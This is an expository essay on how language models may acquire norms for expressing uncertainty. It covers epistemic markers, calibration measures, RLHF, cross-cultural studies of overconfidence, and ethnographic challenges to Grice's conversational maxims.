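# Whose Norms of Expressing Uncertainty Do Trained Language Models Learn?

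## Hedging, confidence and calibration

Language models learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in enormous amounts of human writing, and companies then train them further to answer questions helpfully. Many people now use them to look things up, and a reader who can't check an answer has to judge from its wording how far to trust it. People signal doubt differently across languages and cultures, and a model that learns from people must get its way of expressing doubt from some of them or a mixture.

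*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) sets out three replies that a model might give when asked for the capital of Mauritania: "It's Nouakchott," "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott," and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." All three name the right city, so accuracy about geography is no reason to prefer one over the others. Something in the model's training must therefore tip it towards one of them, and that training reflects the speech habits of particular people. The question is which people those are.

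### Words that signal certainty

Epistemic markers are words or phrases that show how sure a speaker is, such as "I'm 100% certain" or "I'm not sure, maybe". Markers that lower expressed certainty are called hedges (some researchers call them "weakeners"), and those that raise it are called strengtheners or boosters. A plain statement, such as "It's Nouakchott", has no marker.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, sort markers more finely. Some hedges, such as "about" and "somewhat", make the content of a claim less precise, while "I think" and "I believe" lower the speaker's commitment to the claim without changing its content. Among strengtheners, "undoubtedly" expresses certainty directly, while factive verbs like "know" and "realize" presuppose that the claim is true. For example, "she realizes that it's Nouakchott" takes for granted that it is Nouakchott.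 Evidential markers, such as "Wikipedia says" and "I heard", name the source of the information. They can strengthen or weaken a claim, and few listeners would give these two equal weight.

Comparisons of how often speakers express doubt or confidence, such as a claim that one group hedges twice as often as another, depend on which words the researchers count and how they count them. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) is deliberately narrow. Its hedges include "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", and its boosters include "clearly", "definitely" and "certainly". The counting program skips a marker if a negation such as "not" or "never" appears in the three words before it, so "not clearly" counts as neither confidence nor doubt. The list also leaves out "I think", so the program would treat "I think it's Nouakchott" as a plain statement,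 while Zhou and colleagues in *Navigating the Grey Area* would count it as a hedge.

A marker needn't reflect inner doubt. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and models express uncertainty, that speakers also hedge to be polite or to limit blame if they turn out wrong, and that they strengthen their claims to persuade. A community's norm of expression consists of its shared expectations about when and how to signal doubt. Such a norm may call for frequent hedging from people who are nearly always right.

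### Stated confidence and calibration

Verbalized confidence is a model's statement, in words or figures, of how likely its answer is to be right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, called it "verbalized probability" and gave "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples. They distinguished it from the probabilities that a model computes for each next piece of text, because those are probabilities of strings, not of claims. If a true claim can be phrased in a hundred ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even when the claim itself is almost certain.

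But verbalized confidence is itself generated text, so it is unclear what it measures. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which doesn't teach it how often they are right when they do. Lin and colleagues note that even a perfect copy of human confidence would be miscalibrated, because models and people have different strengths and weaknesses. GPT-3, the OpenAI model in their experiments, beat most humans on a computer security quiz but did much worse than them on multiplication problems like 2 × 3 × 7. With human levels of confidence on both, it would be underconfident about security and overconfident about arithmetic. They therefore trained GPT-3 to state confidence based on its own accuracy. For each type of arithmetic problem, they sampled 100 questions and used the share GPT-3 answered correctly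 as the confidence it should state.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the textbook case: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure how far a model falls short, they sort its answers into groups with similar confidence, compare confidence with accuracy inside each group, and average the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

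ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, accₘ is the share of that group's answers that are right, and confₘ is the group's average confidence. The sum runs over all groups.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 42 right, which is 70%. On the other 40 it states 60% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so:

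ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14

The vertical bars in the formula remove the direction of each error. This model was overconfident in the first group, where its confidence exceeded its accuracy, and slightly underconfident in the second, but ECE adds the two errors together. If we keep the signs, the errors partly cancel. Average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 68%, so the net overconfidence is 10 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) uses "overconfidence" in this net sense, to mean that confidence is above accuracy on average, and a high ECE alone doesn't show that a model is overconfident in this way.

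A low ECE can mislead too. A model that gets 68 of 100 questions right and states 68% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its reader can't tell which answers to doubt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a calibration test, uses the Brier score, which exposes this problem. The score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that always states 68% scores about 0.22. A model that stated 100% for the 68 right answers and 0% for the 32 wrong ones would have the same ECE but a Brier score of 0.

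This arithmetic can't be applied to "probably" until someone assigns the word a percentage. Ulmer and colleagues note that researchers either set the number by rule of thumb or take it from surveys in which people rate such words. A number from a survey of English speakers may be wrong for the nearest Japanese word.

### Accuracy, expressed certainty and perceived certainty

How often a speaker is right, how certain the speaker sounds, and how certain a listener takes the speaker to be are three different quantities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a made-up example. A model picks answer C to a multiple-choice question, with an internal probability of 0.46, and then writes an explanation of why C is right. A person who sees only the question and the explanation puts the chance that C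 is right at 0.95. The correct answer is A. The model's internal probability was a good warning that C might be wrong, but the explanation didn't convey it to the reader.

Researchers can also measure perceived certainty by what people do. In their first experiment with human participants for *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues showed people hard trivia questions, each with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Because they never saw the answer itself, they had to decide almost entirely from the wording.

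The gap between speech and judgment is the easiest of these to overlook. Someone who only counted hedges would misjudge how well calibrated both of the following quiz players are. The first starts every answer with "I'm probably wrong, but". In private she gives each answer a 90% chance of being right, yet only six in ten are, so she is modest in speech but overconfident in judgment (in one of several senses that psychologists give the word). Her teammate never hedges and sounds cocky, but his calibration is excellent, since he also puts 90% on his answers and gets nine in ten right.

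People in one country may hedge more than people in another without having a more accurate sense of what they know. A model might also learn the quiz player's phrasing from one part of its training and its numerical confidence from another.

### How training shapes an answer

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), shows how little a base model resembles an assistant. If a user types "What is the capital of France?", the model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and go on listing questions.

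Developers train the model to answer prompts by using fine-tuning examples, which are sample prompts with answers for it to imitate. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that later work built on. Their company, OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts. A rater is a person who writes or judges answers for training, though many papers say "annotator" or "labeler". The rater pool is everyone whose judgments enter a dataset.

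The contractors also compared models' answers and marked which they liked better. A second model, the reward model, learned from this preference data to score any answer as the contractors would. The main model was then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training process adjusted the main model to produce higher-scoring answers.

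A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the raters' choices. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on how far A's score lies above B's, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, 88% when A is two points ahead, and 27% when A is one point behind. To train the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

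Suppose, for illustration, that A is "It's Nouakchott", B is "I think it's Nouakchott", and raters pick A six times in ten. The two scores must then differ by about 0.41. As Lambert explains, RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point. Developers choose the penalty's weight, β, which does not depend on the raters. In the ideal mathematical solution, the odds of producing A rather than B are the starting odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/β). If the starting odds are even, the trained model would choose A over B 60% of the time with β at 1, as the raters did, and more than 98% of the time with β at 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but a low β could turn a mild preference among raters into a near-uniform habit in the model.

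Since 2022, developers of leading models have expanded their training to many rounds and added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer (to a maths problem, say) is right and rewards the model accordingly. Fine-tuning examples often come from other models. Most of the roughly one million examples used to fine-tune Tülu 3, whose developers published the full recipe, were synthetic, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were among the sources. A model can therefore learn phrasing indirectly from another company's raters, by training on text that company's model wrote.

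### Candidate sources of a model's norms

A language model's habits of expressing uncertainty may come from the people who wrote its training text, since the base model learns all its phrases from them. If so, the base model should already show those habits. A habit that appears only after fine-tuning or RLHF more likely comes from the raters. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al.) says that its procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

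Models may also learn the norms of the people who decide how tests are scored. These people choose whether "I don't know" earns any credit, and a developer who wants high scores has a reason to train a model towards whatever earns them.

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists honesty, factuality and style among the topics covered by OpenAI's Model Spec. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) names expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in training Claude. One clause, which appears in the essay *Model Integrity and Character*, calls for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning. An instruction to be calibrated doesn't specify which words should express doubt, so the writers' own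 sense of language may influence that choice.

A model might also learn the norms of the community whose language it is using. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites a long record of linguistic research showing that languages differ in how speakers use epistemic markers and how listeners interpret them. A model that answers in Japanese might follow Japanese speakers, or it might carry English habits over in translation. This candidate overlaps with the people who wrote the training text, since Japanese speakers wrote much of the Japanese that a model learns from. But it also predicts that the model's hedging should change with the language of the conversation, in the direction that linguists have documented.

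The result might also match no human group. If half the writers in a training set hedge 80% of their claims and the other half hedge 10%, a model that learned the average would hedge 45%, which matches neither half. Raters, scoring rules and a low β could then make its hedging even less like any human group's. Researchers disagree about whether that would be a fault. Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate human ways of expressing uncertainty to a degree, because people will read a chatbot's words much as they read a person's. Lin and colleagues also wanted human-like expression, but without direct copying of human text, because a model should express doubt about the questions that it gets wrong itself.

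## Confidence and accuracy in China, Japan, the United States and elsewhere

Psychologists began comparing people's confidence with their accuracy across countries after Lawrence Phillips noticed a difference among students in the 1960s. He was studying judgments of probability in the United States, and students from Asia seemed to answer differently from everyone else, as Yates, Zhu and colleagues recount in *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (1989). He later tested the idea with George Wright at Brunel University in England, asking British people, Malays, Indonesians, Malaysian Indians and Hong Kong Chinese general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of each answer. The Asian groups were more overconfident than the British. The gap appeared among managers and clerks as well as students, whether the questions were in English or in the participants' own languages.

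Those studies left two gaps. First, people tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and are sometimes underconfident on easy ones, so the Asian groups might have looked worse only because the questions were harder for them. Second, Wright and Phillips measured only calibration, which is one part of good judgment. Yates and colleagues tried to address both problems.

### A quiz in three countries

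Each question in the 1989 quiz had two possible answers, for example that potatoes grow better in cool climates or in warm ones. Participants picked one and gave a probability, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%, that it was correct. The researchers compared 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, with 44 students at the University of Michigan on 29 questions that they expected to be equally hard in both countries. In a second study, 92 students at Hokkaido University in Japan answered 75 questions, 26 of them about Japanese subjects. The researchers then drew sets of 29 from the 75 to match the difficulty of the first quiz.

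These are the scores of the median participant in each country:

| | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Overconfidence (average confidence minus share right) | 13.4 points | 7.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 11.7 points | 8.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.209 |

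The Chinese participants were clearly the most overconfident. They said they were 100% confident in nearly half of their answers, but only about 83% of those were right. When they said 70%, they were right only 54.5% of the time. The Japanese did not reliably differ from the Americans on any measure, so the results do not fit a simple division between East and West.

But the Chinese participants did better on discrimination, which is how much a person's confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Someone who says 90% when right and 60% when wrong discriminates well, even if both numbers are too high. The table's third row shows that the Chinese participants reliably discriminated better than the Americans. They also did better than the Japanese, though the evidence for that was weaker.

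These strengths and weaknesses roughly cancelled out, so the three countries' Brier scores did not reliably differ. Yates and colleagues show how by splitting the score into parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers right, so it doesn't depend on anyone's stated confidence. Calibration error works like ECE, except that it squares each gap before averaging. Resolution is a measure of discrimination: it takes the accuracy at each confidence level, subtracts the overall accuracy, and averages the squares of the differences. With all participants' answers pooled, the sums come out as follows:

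China: 0.2174 + 0.0289 − 0.0205 = 0.2258

United States: 0.2189 + 0.0141 − 0.0126 = 0.2204

The Chinese group had about twice the American group's calibration error, but also over 60% more resolution. Neither group's overall score is impressive. A person who guesses every answer with 50% confidence scores 0.25, and 36% of the Americans, 29% of the Chinese and 23% of the Japanese did no better than that.

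Yates and colleagues argue that discrimination is more valuable than calibration, because simple arithmetic can sometimes correct poor calibration. A listener who knows that "100%" from these Beijing students means about 83% can adjust for it, but no adjustment helps with a speaker who sounds equally sure when right and when wrong. Listeners rarely know how much to adjust, though. The researchers therefore warned that replacing vague words with percentages might make international misunderstandings worse, since a percentage appears to mean the same thing everywhere.

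In a third study, 60 students at Peking University and 54 at Michigan estimated 20 quantities. For each quantity they gave a series of estimates, including a low one that they thought had a 1% chance of being above the true value and a high one that they thought had a 1% chance of being below it. If their confidence had been accurate, the true value would have fallen outside that range 2% of the time. For quantities that already existed, such as the length of the Yangtze, it fell outside 59.8% of the time for the Chinese students and 53.8% for the Americans. For future quantities, such as the temperature in a few days, the figures were 53.2% and 41.4%. Both groups were far too confident, and the difference between them was small compared with the error they shared.

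Later quiz studies mostly found the same pattern. *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments* reviews research in which people in China and India, but not Japan, were more overconfident than Westerners, and notes that the difference remained in work that controlled for the share of correct answers. A Chinese review of cross-cultural differences in overconfidence, *过度自信的跨文化差异*, also finds the quiz results consistent, but describes growing interest in whether they apply to real decisions. They may not apply even to other kinds of memory. In *Overconfidence in memory of brand information* (2001), Chinese participants were not overconfident about their memory of brands, and their confidence tracked their accuracy more closely than Westerners' did.

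### Modest manners and calibrated judgment

In 1996 Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka found that people in both Taiwan and the United States expected Americans to be the more overconfident, the opposite of what the quiz results showed. Hsee and Weber, who cite that work in *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions* (1999), found a similar reversal in gambling. They asked 99 students in Chicago and 110 in Shanghai to choose repeatedly between a sure sum and a coin toss, with different amounts. On a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 8 (most willing to gamble), the Chinese students averaged 4.23 and the Americans 3.41, but students in both countries predicted that Americans would gamble more.

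Hsee and Weber suggest that such predictions may come from stereotypes, such as the adventurous American of Western films. People may also judge others' confidence by how they speak, which would mislead them about anyone like the quiz player who starts every answer with "I'm probably wrong, but". Conversation has its own rules, including some that give people reasons to hide ignorance, but people don't have to follow them when filling in a quiz sheet.

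So visible modesty is a poor guide to calibration, both for whole countries and for individual quiz players. A language model that learned to hedge from an unusually modest community would not necessarily hedge the answers it is more likely to get wrong.

### Why might countries differ?

The most mundane explanation is a difference in response style. The Chinese participants may have had the same private doubts as the Americans but used the scale differently, answering "100%" to mean a firm yes. Yates and colleagues raised this possibility, and in 1997 Yates, Lee and Bush tested it by inferring people's judgments instead of relying on the numbers they stated. Hsee and Weber cite the result as evidence that response style can't fully explain the difference.

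*Probability judgment accuracy for general knowledge* compared Turkish and American participants, who expressed their confidence as percentages, as pie diagrams and as odds. In all three formats, the Turkish participants had worse calibration and better discrimination than the Americans, as the Chinese participants did in 1989. If the difference came from how people use percentages, it should have shrunk in the other two formats. A general preference for extreme answers could still carry over between formats, since a person can fill in a whole pie as easily as write "100%".

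Wright and Phillips proposed a more basic cause, that Westerners tend to think in degrees of certainty while Asians more often see things in absolutes. Japan's results fit this badly, and so do Turkey's unless Turks are counted as Asian. Yates and colleagues suggested that a country's economy might matter as much as its traditions, because technologically oriented societies demand the numerical precision that good calibration requires. They also speculated that Chinese society rewarded people more for knowing the answer than for stating their uncertainty accurately. The Turkish study supports the economic explanation, but it compares only two countries, which differ in many other ways. If the economic explanation is right, the calibration of Chinese students should have improved as technology spread through China after 1989, which would be easy to test by repeating the quiz.

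Another proposal is that confidence differs between countries because people differ in how readily they look for counterarguments. Someone who has just chosen "cool climates" can then think of reasons why potatoes might grow better in warm ones, which should lower their confidence if the reasons are good. Schools could encourage or discourage this habit, depending on whether they reward pupils for criticising an answer or for knowing the accepted one. An advantage of this proposal is that it doesn't require China and Japan to be alike. Some evidence on children is compatible with it. Xia, Poorthuis and colleagues (2021), in *Young children's overestimation of performance*, asked 101 Chinese and 98 Dutch children aged four and five to predict how well they would do on a movement task and a memory task. Both groups overestimated themselves to the same extent. If the adult difference is real,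 it may develop later, at school or somewhere else. But predicting one's own performance at a game is not the same as judging whether an answer is right, and the study included no older children, so it can't show when a difference begins.

Lechuga and Wiebe (2011), in *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy The Influence of Holistic Reasoning*, tested a third possibility, that people who reason holistically (attending to a whole situation and its connections more than to separate parts and rules) are more overconfident. They first compared 108 Americans with 100 Mexicans and found the Americans less overconfident. They then randomly assigned 195 bilingual Mexican Americans to answer in English or Spanish, and those who answered in English were less overconfident. Holistic reasoning did not account for the difference. Lechuga's earlier dissertation, *The cross cultural variation of probability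 judgment accuracy* (Lechuga Espino, 2008), had found some support for the idea, since holistic reasoning explained the link between intuitive decision-making and overconfidence. But that link doesn't establish why the national groups differ, and the dissertation's two measures of overconfidence gave inconsistent results.

Differences in education can't explain why the English and Spanish groups in the bilingual experiment answered differently, because random assignment should have given them much the same education on average. Schooling could still matter if people learn different habits in each language and the language of the quiz prompts them to use one set. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Wright and Phillips, who found their British–Asian gap in both English and local languages. Still, the bilingual experiment comes closest to the situation of a language model, which also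 answers in whichever language the user chooses.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" covers several things, and some of the disagreement between studies comes from treating them as one. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, separated three:

- Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, such as believing you got eight quiz questions right when you got five.
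- Overplacement is thinking that you rank higher among other people than you do.
- Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are right, whatever they are.

A person can show one of these forms of overconfidence without the others. A student who is certain that she came last, when she came fourth from the bottom, is overprecise, but she has placed herself too low. Moore and Healy also found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others.

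The two-choice quiz mixes overestimation with overprecision. A participant who averages 82% confidence but gets 69% right is too sure of her answers, and her confidence also implies a higher score than she earned. Asking for a range of values, as in the Yangtze question, comes closer to measuring overprecision alone.

Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018), in *Overconfidence Across Cultures*, measured overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Their first study compared American and British participants with Indian and Chinese participants, and their second used a new task with Americans and Indians. In every culture, difficulty affected overestimation and overplacement as Moore and Healy had described, which suggests that the measures worked similarly across the groups. The Indian participants overestimated themselves more. Neither overplacement nor overprecision differed consistently between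 cultures, and the researchers concluded that earlier reports of greater overconfidence in collectivistic cultures (those that stress the group over the individual) might be less robust than they seemed.

The same three researchers had first reported the reverse, in a poster at a conference that May. *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence* (2018) reported greater overprecision in collectivistic cultures and no systematic difference in overestimation. The published paper is the fuller account and deserves more weight. But the result changed from one kind of overconfidence to another within a year, so neither version supports a confident claim about whole cultures.

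Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, studied overplacement and certainty in 319 students: 81 Japanese, 109 Hong Kong Chinese, 66 Canadians of European descent and 63 Canadians of East Asian descent. The students took a maths test and an empathy test, in which they identified emotions from photographs of eyes. Before and after each test, they had ten tokens to place in ten boxes, one for each tenth of the ranking at their university, to show where they thought they ranked. They could put all ten in one box if they were sure, or spread them out if they were not. Some students, chosen at random, used real coins instead and could keep any they had put in the correct box.

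The results varied with almost every detail of the set-up. Before the empathy test, with only tokens at stake, both groups of Canadians placed themselves 10 to 11 percentile points too high and the Hong Kong students about 6 points too high, while the Japanese were roughly accurate. With real money at stake, all four groups placed themselves 9 to 14 points too high. After the maths test, also with money at stake, the European Canadians were accurate and the Japanese were still almost 9 points too high. Taken separately, these conditions could have supported contradictory conclusions about national character.

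Across both tests, money raised Japanese overplacement by about 11 points, mostly because the paid students' actual ranks were lower. Their predictions rose by less than 4 points, a change that could easily be chance. The figures therefore don't support the idea that Japanese modesty vanishes once money is involved.

Muthukrishna and colleagues had expected the Hong Kong students to be more overprecise than the European Canadians, based on earlier research by Yates and others. Instead, the Hong Kong students spread their tokens most widely, which made them the least certain of the four groups, and they were even less certain when real money was at stake. The measure can't show whether anyone was too certain, because the researchers couldn't work out how wide each student's spread should have been. The payment rule also makes the spreads harder to interpret, since a player who wants the most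 money on average should put every token in the most likely box, however unsure she is. Even so, the Hong Kong students' wide spreads are hard to reconcile with the idea that Asians think in absolutes.

### Rating one's own sense of direction

*Cultural determinants of the gap between self-estimated navigation ability and wayfinding performance* (Walkowiak, Coutrot and colleagues, 2023) used a far larger sample, 383,187 players of the mobile game *Sea Hero Quest* in 46 countries. Players see a map, then steer a boat past a series of buoys. The researchers scored them by how directly they travelled, adjusting for their skill with the controls. Players also answered the question "How good are you at navigating?" by choosing one of four answers, from "very bad" to "very good".

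Across the whole sample, people who rated themselves higher navigated better, but countries with higher self-ratings did not reliably perform better. In the Germanic group (Austria, Germany and Switzerland), 96% of players called themselves good or very good navigators, compared with 84% in the Nordic group and 81% in the group the researchers call Confucian Asia (China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan). Players from the Germanic group, Greece and Turkey overestimated themselves most. Nordic players underestimated themselves most, and the researchers also describe Confucian Asia as a striking case of underestimation.

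Chinese participants therefore appear overconfident in the quizzes and too modest in the boat game. These results are compatible if the two tasks measure different things. A quiz participant gives a number for her confidence in a particular answer, and that number can turn out to be wrong. "Good" has no agreed threshold, so a player's self-rating partly reflects how well people in her country need to do something before they may call themselves good at it. Words such as "probably" raise a similar problem when compared across languages. The navigation scale is also relative, because the researchers rescaled the countries' average self-ratings and average performances to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. A country therefore "underestimates" itself only in comparison with the other 45.

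This is probably the best evidence here that people in different nations describe their abilities differently, and that their descriptions don't correspond to their actual ability. It is weaker evidence about calibration, because nobody stated a probability.

### Students standing in for nations

Most of these comparisons used university students. Yates and colleagues' Chinese group consisted mainly of psychology students, with a few lecturers, who did the quiz as an exercise in a course on judgment, while the American group was paid. The Chinese participants saw the questions one by one on a projector, while the Americans worked through a booklet at their own pace. Muthukrishna and colleagues checked their samples against earlier research and found that their Hong Kong students rated themselves above their peers more than the European Canadians did, the reverse of the usual result. *Gender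 inequality and national gender gaps in overconfidence* mentions a rare exception, a large study of marathon runners in which Asians again tended to be more overconfident than Westerners. Marathon runners aren't typical of their countries either, though they differ from the general population in other ways than students do. The players of *Sea Hero Quest* were also a selected group, since they had smartphones and chose to download a game about navigation.

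Nearly all the studies also use country as a proxy for culture. Walkowiak and colleagues point out that most countries contain several cultures and often several languages. The two Canadian groups in the token experiment lived in the same country, and the bilinguals in Lechuga and Wiebe's experiment changed their confidence without changing countries. The quiz research also covers few places, with China, Japan and the United States appearing repeatedly. The navigation study covers 46 countries, but South Africa is the only one in sub-Saharan Africa.

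## Admitting ignorance in Madagascar, Papua New Guinea, Iran and England

A quiz participant who has no idea whether potatoes prefer cool climates can put the probability at 50%. In conversation, the same person might say that she doesn't know, give a vague answer, guess or change the subject. Her listener has to infer how much she knows from that response.

The best-known account of how listeners do this comes from the philosopher Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (1975) argued that people treat most conversations as joint efforts and expect each other to contribute what the conversation's purpose requires. Grice called this the cooperative principle and divided it into more specific rules, or maxims. Under the maxims of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. The maxims of quality require truth, which rules out saying what you believe to be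 false or "that for which you lack adequate evidence". Other maxims require relevance and clarity.

A speaker who knows only part of the answer can't satisfy both quantity and quality. In Grice's example, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives, and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." This answer is too vague to plan a visit around, but naming a town would mean making a claim without evidence. The listener assumes the speaker is cooperating, and concludes that he doesn't know which town. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature, something the speaker conveys without saying it.

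The conclusion holds only if the speaker would have named the town had he known it. Grice recognised that speakers sometimes refuse to cooperate, either openly ("my lips are sealed") or by quietly breaking a maxim, which can mislead the listener. He also noticed that someone who asks whether a thing is true may start to doubt it if the speaker says yes, adds that it is certain and lists all the evidence. A strengthener can therefore make a speaker seem less certain.

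### Vague answers in Madagascar

In 1976, the linguist Elinor Ochs Keenan used evidence from villagers in Madagascar to argue that Grice's maxim of quantity doesn't hold for Malagasy speakers, because they regularly withhold information their listeners need. *Grice and Universality* (Prince, 1982) quotes her examples, including one in which a person who is asked where her mother is replies, "She is either in the house or at the market." An English listener would probably conclude that she doesn't know which. According to Keenan, Malagasy listeners usually don't, because they don't expect speakers to meet their need for information.

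Keenan gave two reasons for this reticence. New information is scarce and sought after, and a person known to have some enjoys prestige for as long as others lack it. The villagers also hold that responsibility for actions is collective, so they avoid singling out an individual, even as the person responsible for a claim. Haviland's *Minimal Maxims* uses an example from Keenan's work to show how the grammar helps them do this. Instead of "Your brother is looking for you," a messenger would be more likely to say something closer to "There exists looking-for." Keenan also reported that the villagers did give information when it was easy to come by.

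Prince replied that breaking a maxim is different from not having one. English speakers break maxims constantly, and Grice's theory is largely about what listeners conclude when they do. Prince therefore asked what Malagasy listeners conclude. If a speaker gains prestige by giving a vague answer, the listener must have noticed that she could have said more, and the listener can notice this only by expecting her to say a certain amount.

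Keenan also cites an answer to the question of how to open a door: "If one doesn't open it from the inside, the door won't open." Logically, this is also true of a permanently sealed door, so it gives no reason to try the inside. Prince assumed that a Malagasy listener would try the inside anyway, as an English listener would, and argued from the maxim of quantity that the speaker would have said so if the inside didn't work either.

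Prince's argument shows only that Keenan's examples don't rule out the maxim. Keenan never reported what the person at the door concluded, so Prince had to supply the conclusion. The argument from prestige also has a gap, because the listener may already know from other people that the speaker has news. The vague answer would then only preserve an advantage the speaker already had.

Prince also pointed out that Grice never claimed his maxims were universal. Grice didn't say so explicitly, but he called it a "well-recognized empirical fact" that people behave in these ways, having learned to do so in childhood, and he hoped to show that following the maxims is rational for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation. Those are claims about people in general, so evidence from Madagascar is relevant to them.

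For the study of uncertainty, what Malagasy listeners infer from a vague answer matters more than whether Malagasy speakers have the maxim. Grice's traveller concludes that his friend doesn't know the town. On Prince's own reading, a Malagasy listener who gets an answer about as vague concludes that the speaker knows and won't say. A Malagasy speaker who had no idea where her mother was could presumably give the same answer and pass for someone who knew, though Keenan's examples don't show whether people do this.

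### Guarded talk in Zinacantán

Haviland studied conversation in Zinacantán, a Tzotzil-speaking community in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico, where families guard their private affairs from their neighbours. A villager who asks another on the path where he is going may be told "I'm going nowhere." Haviland argues that such exchanges lack cooperation, not the maxim of quantity.

He explains the difference with an incident from Chicago in 1978. A student asked a bus driver which bus went to International House. The driver, who was standing in the door of his own bus, the A bus, replied, "The 'A' bus." His answer was true, but it implied that the A bus was some other bus. The student could be misled only because she expected him to tell her everything relevant.

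This defence works for one surly driver but is harder to apply to a whole community. If every uninformative answer counts as a lack of cooperation, no conversation could be evidence against the maxim. Haviland's stronger evidence is that Zinacantecs draw regular conclusions from evasive answers. When a flower seller says he sold "a little", listeners infer that he sold everything. If he says the flowers didn't sell, they infer that he made a profit but may have some left. An outsider who took the seller at his word would underestimate his sales, but neighbours can correct for the convention, much as a listener could learn to discount the Beijing students' stated confidence.

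Zinacantecs can also say "I don't know" quite freely. In Haviland's transcripts, a healer and her host both say it about whether some embers will stay lit, and a farmer says it when someone asks who owns a bucket. They are guarded about private matters, so a single rate of "I don't know" for the whole community would hide the difference between topics.

Sometimes a speaker acts as if he doesn't know something because he has no right to announce it. Haviland recorded a customer asking a flower vendor for a price. The vendor had been selling those flowers all morning and knew the price, but he asked their owner, because only the owner had the authority to set it. Asking the owner also suggested to the customer that the vendor was in no position to haggle.

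Hedges can also serve as refusals. In Tepoztlán, another Mexican community, some people from the city wanted to rent a house, but the owner was out and his wife was wary of them. When they asked for her telephone number, she said she wasn't very sure, but she thought it began with eight. Anyone counting epistemic markers would record two hedges, although she probably had little doubt about her own number. A language model trained on a transcript of this conversation would learn from those words, and nothing in them marks her answer as a refusal.

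### Speech that nobody vouches for

Senft (2008), in *The Case*, challenged the maxim of quality, which concerns whether people have grounds for what they say, rather than how much they say, which was Keenan's concern. He had spent 40 months in the field studying the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea, who speak Kilivila. They name several varieties of their language and by default use *biga sopa*, which Senft translates as joking or lying speech, or "speech which is not vouched for". If a remark gives offence, the speaker can call it *sopa*, something he didn't really mean, and etiquette then forbids the listener to be offended.

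A speaker who wants to commit himself to the truth of what he says switches to *biga mokwita*, or true speech, and announces the switch with the formula "Now I will speak true language!" People seldom do this in conversation because it is dangerous. According to Senft, a listener who felt insulted might even hire an expert in black magic to kill the speaker. On a few occasions, such as litigation and the counting of yams at harvest, everyone assumes that people are using true speech.

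Senft concluded that truth is generally irrelevant to everyday Trobriand conversation. The linguist Stephen Levinson had defended Grice against Keenan by suggesting that exceptional practices belong to particular kinds of talk and get their meaning by departing from what listeners normally expect. Senft answered that this can't explain *biga sopa*. His objection is fair, since on his account *biga sopa* is the normal way to talk.

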